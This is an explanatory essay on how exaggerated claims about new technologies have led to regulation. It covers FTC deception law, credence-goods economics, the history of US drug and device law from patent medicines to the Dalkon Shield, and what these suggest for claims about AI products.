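# How exaggerated claims about new technologies have shaped regulation, and what this suggests for AI

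## What is overclaiming, and how can it lead to regulation?

Overclaiming means making claims that go well beyond the evidence. Sellers of new technologies sometimes do this when they say that a medicine cures a disease, that a machine detects lies or that a car can steer itself, and few buyers can check. Governments have at times responded with new laws. The textbook example is patent medicines, the bottled remedies that American firms once sold for almost every illness. Regulators now face the problem again in "AI washing", where a company makes false or unsupported claims that its product uses artificial intelligence, or about what its AI can do. Exaggerated claims and public anger have often coincided with a disaster or the influence of a trade interest, so it takes some care to determine which of them led to a law.

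An overclaim is a statement by a seller or developer that a product does more, or is safer, than the evidence available at the time supports, whether or not the speaker knows it. Such statements can be capability claims, about what a product can do, or safety claims, about how unlikely it is to cause harm or how well its maker controls the risk. One kind of claim can be true of a product when the other is false. For example, a drug may work as its label promises and still poison people.

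In 2018, Microsoft made a broader claim than its evidence supported when it announced in a press release that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recounts how outside researchers soon showed that this equality disappeared when the comparison covered whole documents or used expert translators.

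### Fraud, puffery, honest error and failed forecasts

According to Raji and colleagues, a seller commits fraud in the legal sense only by misrepresenting something knowingly or on purpose, to a victim who honestly trusted what the seller said. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described an example, in which traders mixed stones of the same colour and shape as the grains into the rice they sold. Knowledge is hard to prove, and a law that covered only fraud would protect any seller who avoided looking at the evidence. American consumer law therefore goes further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, does not have to prove that the seller intended to deceive, or even that anybody was deceived. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect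 the choice of product.

Puffery is vague praise that courts treat as opinion and do not require the seller to prove. The standard example is Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the slogan alone was not a statement of fact on which a consumer could justifiably rely. A statement of fact has to be specific and measurable enough to be proved false. The court found that the slogan did convey measurable facts when it appeared with advertisements comparing fresh tomatoes with a rival's remanufactured paste, but that Pizza Hut had offered no evidence that those facts influenced anyone's purchase.

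Whether a boast counts as puffery therefore depends on its context. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" tried the puffery defence and lost, because its other claims were so inflated that, in the FTC's view, the phrase would lead buyers to give them more credence. Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, argues instead that the category should cover claims whose truth is too difficult for a court to evaluate, a standard based more on the limits of courts than on the gullibility of buyers. If she is right, a boast can stop being puffery once somebody devises a good test for it, which matters for new technologies because they are usually promoted before such tests exist.

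An honest error is a claim that the evidence supported when the seller made it but that later evidence overturned. An overclaim may use the same words, but the seller lacked the evidence to support it at the time. In 2014 Nest Labs, a maker of household devices, recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that users could silence with a wave of the hand, after finding in testing that people could switch it off accidentally. Any earlier assurance that the alarm was dependable was an honest error if Nest had tested the gesture properly before launch, and an overclaim if it had not.

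Forecasts are harder to classify because no one can check them at the time. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) collects several statements about self-driving cars. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015, and then repeatedly had to walk back or qualify such statements. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2017 that the industry could realise the vision "right now". Thais counts both as hype, meaning any performance claim without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. It seems fairer to treat them differently. "Cars will drive themselves in two years" is a forecast, and if it fails, the speaker was merely wrong. "Right now" is a claim about the present, so a listener could have asked for evidence immediately.

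Officials can enforce this definition through the substantiation rule, which requires a seller to have adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it. In the rule's modern form, set out by the FTC (1984), a firm needs a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before it publishes the advertisement. If the advertisement cites a level of proof, with words like "tests prove", the firm must have at least that much. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts in the field think reasonable. A maker of heart monitors therefore needs more evidence than a maker of reading lamps.

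Under this rule, a firm that advertises a claim before it has proof breaks the law even if it finds the proof later. The FTC may decide not to prosecute if the claim turns out to be true.

### Why buyers cannot always correct a false claim

Many markets don't need such a rule. A restaurant that lies about its soup, for example, loses its customers. Whether this works depends on how well buyers can judge quality, and economists classify goods on that basis. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge well even after using them.

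Economists have since used the term "credence good" in two senses, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes. In the first, the customer can tell whether the car runs again but not whether it needed the new gearbox. In the second, the customer cannot tell even afterwards what he received, as with organic food or low-emission electricity. Technologies of measurement and prediction often fit the second sense. For example, someone whom a test labels as high-risk may never learn whether the label was right.

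Trade in credence goods shows the strain. Dulleck and his co-authors, reviewing earlier studies, cite an estimate by the US Department of Transportation that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss finding that ordinary people were a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. Neither figure proves cheating, since doctors may simply be more cautious patients. Their own experiment isolates the causes better. They had 936 people play buyers and sellers of an expert service and varied four conditions in every combination:

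- whether the seller had to supply a quality sufficient for the buyer's need (liability)
- whether the seller had to charge for the quality actually supplied
- whether buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before
- whether buyers could choose among several sellers.

Liability made a large difference, while letting sellers build a reputation did little. When sellers could get away with inadequate work, competition lowered prices and increased trade but did not make the market more efficient. The experiment's rules made it impossible for liable sellers to supply too little, and no court enforces liability that perfectly. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reputation and competition alone will fix a credence market. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) supports the same conclusion with a theoretical model in which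 no stable outcome is free of fraud.

The FTC examines a deception case closely before bringing it if the product is cheap, often bought and easy for consumers to evaluate. It reasons that sellers who want repeat business have little reason to lie about such products.

### How bad products drive out good ones

False claims also hurt honest sellers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after the American word for a bad used car, explains how. An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism.

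Suppose a market offers 100 devices. Fifty work, and each of these costs 60 to make and is worth 100 to a buyer. The other fifty do nothing, and each costs 10 to make and is worth 0. Every seller claims that their devices work, and buyers cannot tell which do. A buyer has an even chance of getting a working device, so the most a device is worth to him is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. At that price an honest seller loses 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers realize that only useless devices remain, the price falls to zero, and the sellers of those devices leave too, because they would lose 10 on each. Fifty trades that would each have created 40 of value never happen, a total loss of 2,000. All of this loss comes from honest sales that did not take place, since no buyer was cheated out of any money, and Akerlof insisted on counting such losses as part of the cost of dishonesty.

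Whether the market collapses depends on the share of devices that work. Honest sellers can stay as long as the average device is worth at least 60, which requires at least 60 of every 100 to work. If 70 work, the price can reach 70, at which an honest seller earns 10 per device and a seller of duds earns 60. The market survives for the moment, but newcomers will notice that selling duds earns six times as much.

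Akerlof's own model gives a worse outcome, and no one in it has to tell an explicit lie. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and buyers value any given car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car should sell. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality *p*/2, and a buyer values it at 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4. This is below the price whatever *p* is, so no car sells.

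Real markets rarely vanish like this, partly because sellers find ways to prove themselves. Akerlof mentions guarantees, brand names and licences. In the device market, a money-back guarantee costs an honest seller nothing, while a seller of duds has to refund the price and loses 10. But buyers can claim only if they notice the failure. Buyers of an experience good will notice, but buyers of a credence good may use a dud contentedly for years, so the guarantee doesn't separate honest sellers from sellers of duds. The economic case for a public rule is strongest in markets of this second kind, where private remedies are weakest.

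### Why honest firms may ask for regulation

In the device market, buyers can judge a firm only by the average for its industry. The industry therefore has a collective reputation, which is trust placed in the whole industry that one firm's conduct can damage for all. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models how such a reputation forms and why it is so hard to repair. Outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they judge a member partly on what they know of him and partly on how his group has behaved. If they saw the record perfectly, the group's reputation would be irrelevant, and if they saw none of it, no member would have any reason to protect that reputation.

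If many members cheat during a single bad period, they spoil their records and have less to lose by cheating again. New members arrive with clean records, but outsiders cannot tell them from the old ones and suspect them too. If the suspicion lasts long enough, the newcomers also gain too little from honesty, so they cheat, and the next arrivals face the same distrust. In the model, one bad period can permanently damage the group's reputation, whereas one period of strict enforcement has no lasting effect. Tirole calls this asymmetry an example, not a general theorem. He was also writing chiefly about corruption and about workers inside a firm, so applying the argument to firms inside an industry takes a further step, although both cases involve noisy records and pooled trust.

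An honest firm that can get only 50 for a device worth 100 has a reason to want a regulator. If an inspector removed the duds, the price could rise towards 100, and the firm would earn more even after paying up to 40 per device for the inspection. A company that asks the government to regulate its own industry may therefore be sincere.

It can also be a way to shut out competitors, and a firm can easily have both motives. Suppose the inspection costs each firm a flat 1,000. A firm selling fifty working devices pays 20 per device and keeps half of its 40 margin. A firm selling ten equally good devices pays 100 per device and closes. The large firm benefits from losing both the cheats and an honest rival. Akerlof saw a related danger in private remedies, which tend to concentrate power "with ill consequences of their own".

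### Four routes from claim to rule

The most familiar route to regulation is injury, where legislators act because people have been hurt, whether or not anyone made a false claim. The history published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traces the Biologics Control Act of 1902 to two contaminated products. An antitoxin made from the serum of a horse with tetanus killed at least twelve children in St. Louis, and a smallpox vaccine killed nine in New Jersey. The medical society of the District of Columbia proposed the law, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it with hardly any publicity.

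The word "overclaiming" is more useful when reserved for cases in which a seller made an identifiable claim that the evidence did not support. A broader definition could include the antitoxin, since the FTC sees every sale as carrying an implied promise that the product is fit for its purpose, and the antitoxin broke that promise. But that definition would make every safety law in history a response to overclaiming, which is too broad to explain anything.

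Exaggerated claims are sometimes exposed before they do great harm. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used Amazon's face recognition product Rekognition, at its default setting, to compare members of Congress with a database of police photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, and people of colour were over-represented among the errors. Amazon answered that police should use a confidence threshold of 95 or 99 per cent. Raji and colleagues point out that Amazon's own promotion had used 80 or 85 per cent, and that the advice to go higher was in manuals that customers did not read. Such an exposure gives legislators a case for regulation, but it can also change companies' behaviour without legislation. Thais credits *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit that found racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition, with pushing the companies to make their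 systems safer.

An exaggerated claim can also lead to regulation without being exposed, when lawmakers believe it and regulate the product as advertised. Critics can encourage this belief as readily as salespeople do. The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's publicity but presents the technology as terrifying instead of wonderful. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica alarmed the public with its supposed mastery of voter manipulation, but according to one account quoted by Raji and her co-authors, its product was barely better than chance at giving people the right personality scores.

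*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argues more generally that scholars and officials usually assume deployed AI products work, and go straight on to ask whether they are fair, explainable or open to abuse. It cites a review of AI ethics guidelines in which only one document explicitly stated that AI should work as the public expects. Audits of hiring software are an example of this assumption. Auditors mainly check that the selection rate for protected groups is at least 80 per cent of the rate for others, and seldom check whether the software can pick good employees, so a tool that chose at random would pass. The 80 per cent rule would then protect applicants from biased use of a predictive ability that the product may not have, but not from being rejected for no reason.

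That 2022 paper listed loss of control over very capable AI among the "extremely premature" worries, on the grounds that so much AI did not work. This argument is weaker now, because the most capable systems have advanced far beyond what existed then. The complaint about the hiring audit is unaffected, because progress in the best models is no evidence that a particular vendor's product does what the vendor claims.

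The last route is through competitors, who have the expertise to spot a rival's overclaim and the money to challenge it. In 1997, Pizza Hut first took its complaint about the slogan to the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. Dissatisfied with the result, it sued under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets a business sue over false advertising likely to damage it. It won a jury verdict, an injunction and $467,619.75 in damages, but the Fifth Circuit overturned all three. The same jury had found two of three Pizza Hut television advertisements false or misleading. Competitors use their expertise for their own advantage, both when they sue a rival and when they lobby for a statute.

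### What the rule can look like

Overclaiming can lead to several kinds of response. Premarket approval keeps a product off the market until a regulator accepts the evidence for it. Limits on use allow the sale but forbid particular applications, typically those where an error would do the most harm. Limits on wording restrict only what the seller may call the product or promise about it. Disclosure rules require the seller to tell buyers something they could not find out themselves, such as how often a test is wrong. Penalties for false statements apply after the claim has been made. The substantiation rule belongs in this group because officials normally see the seller's evidence only when they investigate. Under self-regulation, the industry creates an organisation that sets and enforces rules for its own members.

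These measures affect legitimate uses very differently, meaning uses for which there is evidence that the product does what its seller claims at acceptable risk. In the device market, a compulsory test costing 15 per device would drive out devices that don't work while leaving working ones worth selling. A test costing 45 would exceed the 40 of value that a working device creates, so working devices would disappear too. A penalty for false statements costs honest sellers much less, but it works only if someone discovers the falsehood, which may take decades in a credence market.

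### Did the claim cause the rule?

A false claim followed by a law is not yet a false claim that caused a law. Three questions help to tell them apart.

Whether a claim was unsupported depends on what evidence existed when the seller made it, and whether the seller had any of that evidence. A claim now known to be false may have been respectable science at the time.

Lawmakers can act on an exaggerated claim in two ways. They can believe it and legislate against a power the product doesn't have, or they can disbelieve it and legislate against the false claim itself. Both responses leave evidence in hearings, committee reports and the text of the statute. The statute may ban a statement, a use or a contaminant, and one that deals only with contaminants is poor evidence of anger about advertising.

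No one can be certain whether a rule would have come without the exaggerated claim, but there are clues. If a bill sat in committee for years and then passed within weeks of a disaster, it probably passed because of the disaster. If neighbouring countries adopted the same rule without having had the scandal, the scandal was probably not essential. The Act of 1902 is not a case of overclaiming, because the known record concerns contamination and no particular promise, and the children's deaths would have been reason enough for the Act anyway.

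Even careful answers rest on a skewed set of cases, because historians write about the overclaims that ended in a famous law, and nobody keeps a list of those that ended in nothing. Raji and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. They drew 283 failures from a database of more than 800 AI controversies that journalists had helped to compile. Their sample shows many ways AI products fail but not how often they fail, because the database left out products that worked or failed unnoticed. One company in their paper, the start-up ScaleFactor, sold small businesses an AI that it said would replace their accountants, but former employees said dozens of human accountants did most of the work by hand. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again. For each company that prompted a law, there must be a great many like ScaleFactor, in every industry and period,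 that did not.

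## Was it false cures or deaths that produced modern drug law?

Both mattered, but at different stages. Congress passed the main American laws on medicines and medical devices in 1906, 1912, 1938, 1962 and 1976. False claims largely explain what reformers wrote into the bills, while deaths and injuries do more to explain why Congress finally passed bills that had waited for years. The exception is the 1912 law, which Congress passed in response to a court decision.

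### The patent-medicine exposé

In *The Great American Fraud*, a series for *Collier's Weekly*, the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams (1905) estimated that Americans would spend about $75 million on patent medicines that year. He divided those meant to be swallowed into harmless frauds and dangerous drugs.

Liquozone was his example of a harmless fraud. A Chicago firm sold it as a drinkable germ-killer and recommended it for illnesses including asthma, gout and malaria, but it was only water with a little sulphuric and sulphurous acid. Lederle Laboratories in New York tested it on guinea pigs for the magazine. The firm's representative chose 12 of 24 animals infected with anthrax to receive Liquozone, and within a day all 24 were dead. In a smaller test with diphtheria, all six treated animals died, while two of the three untreated ones lived. The representative agreed that the tests were fair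 and that Liquozone had failed.

Orangeine, a headache powder, belonged to the dangerous group. Its makers advertised that it strengthened the heart, although its active ingredient, acetanilid, weakened it. Adams listed 23 people who had reportedly died between October 1903 and August 1905 after taking remedies that contained acetanilid, based on newspaper accounts. He also blamed the powders for a rise in deaths from heart failure in New York, but his only evidence was that the advertising had spread at about the same time. The false claim and the deaths were part of the same complaint against Orangeine, since people took a poison because its seller had told them it was good for the heart.

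Adams also explained why buyers had not found the sellers out. Most sick people recover whatever they take, and the testimonials came from survivors who credited the medicine. Newspapers could have warned the public, but they depended on the advertising. F. J. Cheney, who made a catarrh remedy, printed a clause in red on his advertising contracts cancelling them if a hostile law passed. When a bill threatened the trade in Illinois, he reminded about forty newspapers of the clause, and by his own account every one ran an article within a week.

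### Why Congress acted in 1906

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned medicines with labels that were "false or misleading in any particular". It also made sellers disclose alcohol, opium, cocaine and several other drugs on the label. Sellers did not need approval before selling a product, and the Act did not cover newspaper advertisements.

Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, test three explanations for the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act: that it protected consumers from deception, that it gave some businesses an advantage over others, and that officials and journalists promoted it for their own benefit. They find support for all three. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted rules that would hurt cheaper blends, and makers of one kind of baking powder wanted rules against another. Doctors worried about the dangers of patent medicines but were also losing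 patients to them. Large food companies wanted one federal law in place of many state laws. Harvey Wiley, who ran the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, stood to gain a larger agency, and he helped the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams gather material.

These groups had blocked one another's bills since the 1890s. Law and Libecap argue that the exposés broke the deadlock by making opposition politically damaging. To test this, they compare a March 1903 Senate vote on whether to consider a similar bill with the 21 February 1906 vote on the bill that became the Act. In 1903, senators were about 14 percentage points less likely to vote yes for every extra dollar of patent medicine their state produced per head. By 1906 the effect had shrunk to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The strength of the Women's Christian Temperance Union, which objected to the alcohol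 in patent medicines, had become a significant predictor of a yes vote. Senators from the straight-whiskey states strongly favoured the bill in both years.

The statistical evidence is weaker than this summary makes it sound. The patent-medicine and temperance effects were each significant in one year and not in another, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could explain both changes. The Senate also passed the 1906 bill by 63 votes to 4, so most of the senators the analysis counts as not voting yes must have been absent rather than opposed.

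The narrative evidence is better. After Adams's articles, Congress received many petitions to regulate patent medicines, and the journal of the American Medical Association reprinted the series for doctors, who lobbied in turn. *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago meat-packers, probably had less influence on the Senate. A socialist newspaper had already serialised it, but it came out as a book a few days after the Senate voted. It had more influence on the bill's final stages that summer and on a separate meat inspection law.

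Deaths played a smaller part in the 1906 Act than in later laws. Law and Libecap find little evidence that processed food was poisoning people on a large scale, and no single disaster preceded the vote. Of the five laws, the 1906 Act comes closest to being a response to the exposure of exaggerated claims. But the 1903 bill already covered patent medicines, so the exposé helped pass that provision rather than create it.

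### Why a false cancer cure was legal

Wiley expected his chemists to enforce the Act by testing products. According to *Commemorating the 80th Anniversary* (Junod, 2018), a talk on the law that later replaced the Act, he thought offenders would stop once the chemists explained the violations they had found. Chemical tests could show whether a bottle contained opium, but not whether its contents cured cancer, and the Act did not clearly state that it covered claims about cures.

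O. A. Johnson shipped tablets and liquids from Missouri as a cancer treatment, under names like "Cancerine". The labels included the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act", so he used the new law as an advertisement. Prosecutors charged that the products were worthless and that Johnson knew it. No jury considered the charge, because the trial judge held that the Act did not cover claims of cure. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the judge in *United States v. Johnson* (1911).

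Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held for the majority that the Act banned false statements about what a medicine was, not about what it would do. The specific offences it listed all concerned identity, such as selling an imitation or hiding the alcohol content. The Act also punished sellers who did not know a label was false. Holmes thought it reasonable to punish innocent mistakes about ingredients, but unlikely that Congress meant to punish "mistaken praise". He added that Congress had left a bureau of chemists to decide whether labels were false, and that it was unlikely to have wanted to set standards where medical opinions were "far apart".

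Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered for the three dissenters that doctors disagree about many treatments, but some claims are "downright falsehoods" that no doctor would defend. He also had the stronger argument about what Congress had meant. The Senate had passed a version that covered only statements about ingredients, but the final Act covered any statement about the article itself. Officials had already brought nearly thirty uncontested cases against false cures, including one in which a seller of "Cancerine" pleaded guilty. Law and Libecap quote the patent-medicine makers' trade association, which had warned that a broad definition of drugs would "practically destroy" its members' sales.

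President William Howard Taft told Congress that the decision left even knowingly false claims of cure outside the Act. Congress responded with the Sherley Amendment of 23 August 1912, which banned "false and fraudulent" statements about curative effects. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the amendment in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916), a dispute over a remedy called Eckman's Alterative, in an opinion by Justice Hughes.

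The amendment brought false cures under the law, but the word "fraudulent" required prosecutors to prove intent to deceive. A seller who had never tested his medicine could say he believed in it, which made him safer from prosecution than one who had tested it and hidden the result. Law and Libecap conclude that the patent-medicine trade, which had provoked much of the demand for the Act, escaped effective regulation. They add that many sellers were fly-by-night firms, which made prosecution even harder.

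### The elixir that killed more than 100 people

By 1933 the FDA, which had taken over the Bureau's enforcement work, wanted a new law. It exhibited products that were legal under the old one, and a reporter called the exhibition "The American Chamber of Horrors". *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, describes exhibits such as Banbar, a worthless "cure" for diabetes; Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users; and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. The case for the bill therefore rested on both false cures and injuries from the start.

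Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill in June 1933, and it took five years to pass. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, calls the struggle "a campaign of attrition", but writes that there was seldom reason to doubt some law would pass. Its supporters fought mainly to keep Congress from removing the provisions they thought essential.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug for bacterial infections. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, this family of medicines had become famous in 1936, when one of them cured President Franklin Roosevelt's son of a severe throat infection. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze.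 The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) puts the death toll at 105. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. FDA inspectors could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the label had read "solution", they could not have seized it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles and, with help from state and local officials, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

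Massengill sold an effective drug in a solvent it had not tested, which makes this a case of injury more than of overclaiming. The company had made no false promise of a cure. The word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol, but that did not cause the deaths.

In June 1938 Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which banned false claims of cure and no longer required proof of fraud. That ban went back to the original campaign of 1933, but according to Ballentine, the requirement that companies show the FDA a new drug was safe before selling it was added after the elixir deaths. The deaths therefore probably hastened a ban that was coming anyway and led to premarket approval, which might otherwise not have come for decades. Britain's history supports this reading. Britain had no such disaster in the 1930s and did not begin reviewing new drugs for safety before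 sale until the 1960s, after thalidomide.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes the general theory behind this account, the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event stirs public opinion and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. It competes with capture theory, in which businesses obtain the rules that suit them. But a tragedy does not determine which rule will follow. Massengill's owner denied any responsibility, insisting that there had been "no error in the manufacture", and Congress could have treated the deaths as one firm's blunder. But according to Gaw's *Drugs that will take little lives*, a report by the Secretary of Agriculture presented the deaths as avoidable, and the stalled bill was then redrafted. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, linked the deaths to earlier deaths and blindness from other new drugs and called for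 a law requiring all medicines to be safe.

Campbell's agency gained from that law, as Wiley's had in 1906. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, stresses how the agency's officials used such opportunities to extend their influence. That they wanted a larger agency does not make their argument wrong, since a few simple animal tests would have revealed the poison.

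### How thalidomide led to a rule about effectiveness

The 1938 Act required evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If a company falsely claimed that a drug worked, the FDA had to prove the claim false after the drug was on sale.

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. His main concern was high prices, but witnesses also described how companies promoted new drugs to doctors with exaggerated claims and little mention of side effects. One advertisement of the period for Pfizer's antibiotic mixture Sigmamycin showed the business cards of eight doctors who supposedly favoured the drug. A journalist tried to contact them and found that none existed.

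Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that would have made companies prove that a drug worked and, after three years, license their patents to competitors. The American Medical Association opposed the proof requirement, arguing that only long use by many doctors could show whether a drug was effective. Drug companies opposed the patent licensing requirement, and by the summer of 1962 a Senate committee had removed it and weakened much of the rest of the bill.

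Then Americans learned about thalidomide. The German company Chemie Grünenthal had sold this sedative since 1957 as exceptionally safe, and its British distributor had advertised that pregnant women could take it with complete safety. Neither firm had evidence for these claims. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told her story. Congress quickly strengthened the bill, but left out the patent provision, and passed it that October as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments.

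The amendments required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a new drug had the effect its maker claimed. In Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that lawmakers used the tragedy as an excuse for rules that would have done little or nothing to prevent it. They are right about the effectiveness requirement, since thalidomide did work as a sedative and Kelsey had stopped it with the safety powers of 1938.

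Thalidomide influenced the rest of the law more than they acknowledge. The American distributor had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials, with poor records of who took it, and the amendments tightened control of such trials. Under the old law, an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time, so Kelsey had to keep finding new objections. The new law required the agency to actively approve a drug.

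The 1962 law is best known for its rule on drug effectiveness, which came out of Kefauver's hearings. Congress passed the law because of the thalidomide disaster, even though the claim at the centre of that disaster was about safety.

### What happened when experts checked the old claims

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. This allowed an unusual test of how many of the industry's claims were true. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs, and the Academy set up 30 panels of specialists. The panels examined more than 3,000 products and about 16,000 claims, using their own clinical knowledge, published studies and evidence from the manufacturers. They rated each claim on a scale from "effective" to "ineffective". The FDA then decided what to do about each product, in a programme called the Drug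 Efficacy Study Implementation, or DESI.

By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 legally sold products effective and 1,051, or about 31 per cent, ineffective. It had not yet decided on the other 167.

The share of products that failed does not measure how many claims were false. The panels ran no new trials, and a lack of good evidence does not prove that a drug is useless. Many of the products that failed were fixed mixtures of drugs that worked individually but that nobody had shown to work better together. One was Panalba, a popular mixture of two antibiotics, whose maker, Upjohn, fought its removal in court until it lost in 1970. But a product could also pass because it worked for one disease, even if its maker had recommended it for others.

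DESI also shows how slow it is to check claims after a product is on sale. The law passed in 1962, and the FDA was still deciding cases 22 years later. Patients kept buying many of the ineffective drugs in the meantime.

### Did the 1962 law cost more than it saved?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it did. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, he compared what consumers gained from the removal of ineffective drugs with what they lost because effective ones never reached the market.

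To estimate the loss, Peltzman modelled how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. His model used the size of the prescription drug market two years earlier, because a large market encourages research and a new drug then took about two years to develop. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an account by critics of the agency, reports that the model matched the years before 1962 well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards. Companies introduced about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970, down from 42 a year between 1951 and 1962. Peltzman concluded that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug spending.

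Attributing the model's whole gap to the law assumes that nothing else changed in 1962. But new drug introductions had started to fall before the law took effect, and they also fell in Britain, where companies faced looser rules. After thalidomide, companies everywhere had reasons to be more careful, and the easier discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s may have been running out. Introductions fell further in the United States than in Britain, however, so the law probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but not all.

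The number of lost drugs is also a poor measure of their value. If the law had kept out only useless products, a fall from 42 to 16 would have been a success. Peltzman reasoned that if many of the drugs introduced before 1962 had been useless, doctors would have noticed and stopped prescribing them, and sales would have dropped. Sales had not dropped much, so he inferred that few of the drugs were useless.

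This inference treats medicines as experience goods, which buyers can judge by using them. Many are closer to credence goods, because most patients recover anyway, as Adams had pointed out, and cannot tell whether the drug helped. A useless drug can therefore keep its sales. The DESI reviewers judged the evidence instead of inferring quality from sales, and they failed nearly a third of the products. Their results suggest that Peltzman underestimated the benefit of the law, perhaps by a great deal. They do not refute him completely, because they covered many mixtures and variants of existing drugs, while his main count covered new chemical substances.

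Peltzman's critics find it harder to dispute that useful drugs arrived late. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain between 1963 and 1973, while the FDA approved none. High blood pressure causes strokes, so some Americans probably died for lack of those drugs. They are much harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug, and no newspaper published their names. This may help explain why estimates like Peltzman's met what another Cato essay calls an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers.

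Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds a harm that Peltzman's original calculation left out. While patients wait for the FDA to approve a treatment, many use unproven alternatives outside the agency's control, so a strict rule for new medicines can increase the use of bad ones. Mulligan also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Because the makers of those vaccines still had to test them in large trials, this is evidence against delay more than against requiring proof. It suggests that, by deciding faster, a regulator can avoid much of the cost that Peltzman measured and still keep the requirement that Kefauver wanted.

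### The Dalkon Shield and the law on devices

The 1962 law left out medical devices. A company that sold a contraceptive pill had to prove that it prevented pregnancy, but a company that sold a contraceptive device did not. (Dietary supplements later escaped the duty to prove effectiveness by a different route.)

In February 1970 Hugh Davis, a gynaecologist at Johns Hopkins University, published a study of the Dalkon Shield, a plastic contraceptive device that doctors placed in the womb. He reported a pregnancy rate of 1.1 per cent a year, about as good as the pill. He had followed 640 women for only five and a half months on average, and he had advised some of them to use contraceptive foam as well. His count would have missed pregnancies that nobody had yet noticed. He did not mention in the article that he owned 35 per cent of the company that held the rights to the device.

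The drug company A. H. Robins bought the Shield that June and promoted it using the 1.1 per cent figure. By then Davis's own updated records showed 26 pregnancies among 832 women, or about 3 per cent. Several later studies found rates near 5 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 users would have about 500 pregnancies a year instead of the 110 the article implied.

More than two million American women used the Shield. Its string, made of many fine threads inside a sheath, could draw bacteria into the womb, and women who became pregnant while using it risked severe infection. The false claim made the danger worse, because each unexpected pregnancy exposed a woman to that risk. Robins stopped American sales in June 1974, after reports of deaths, and thousands of lawsuits drove the company into bankruptcy in 1985.

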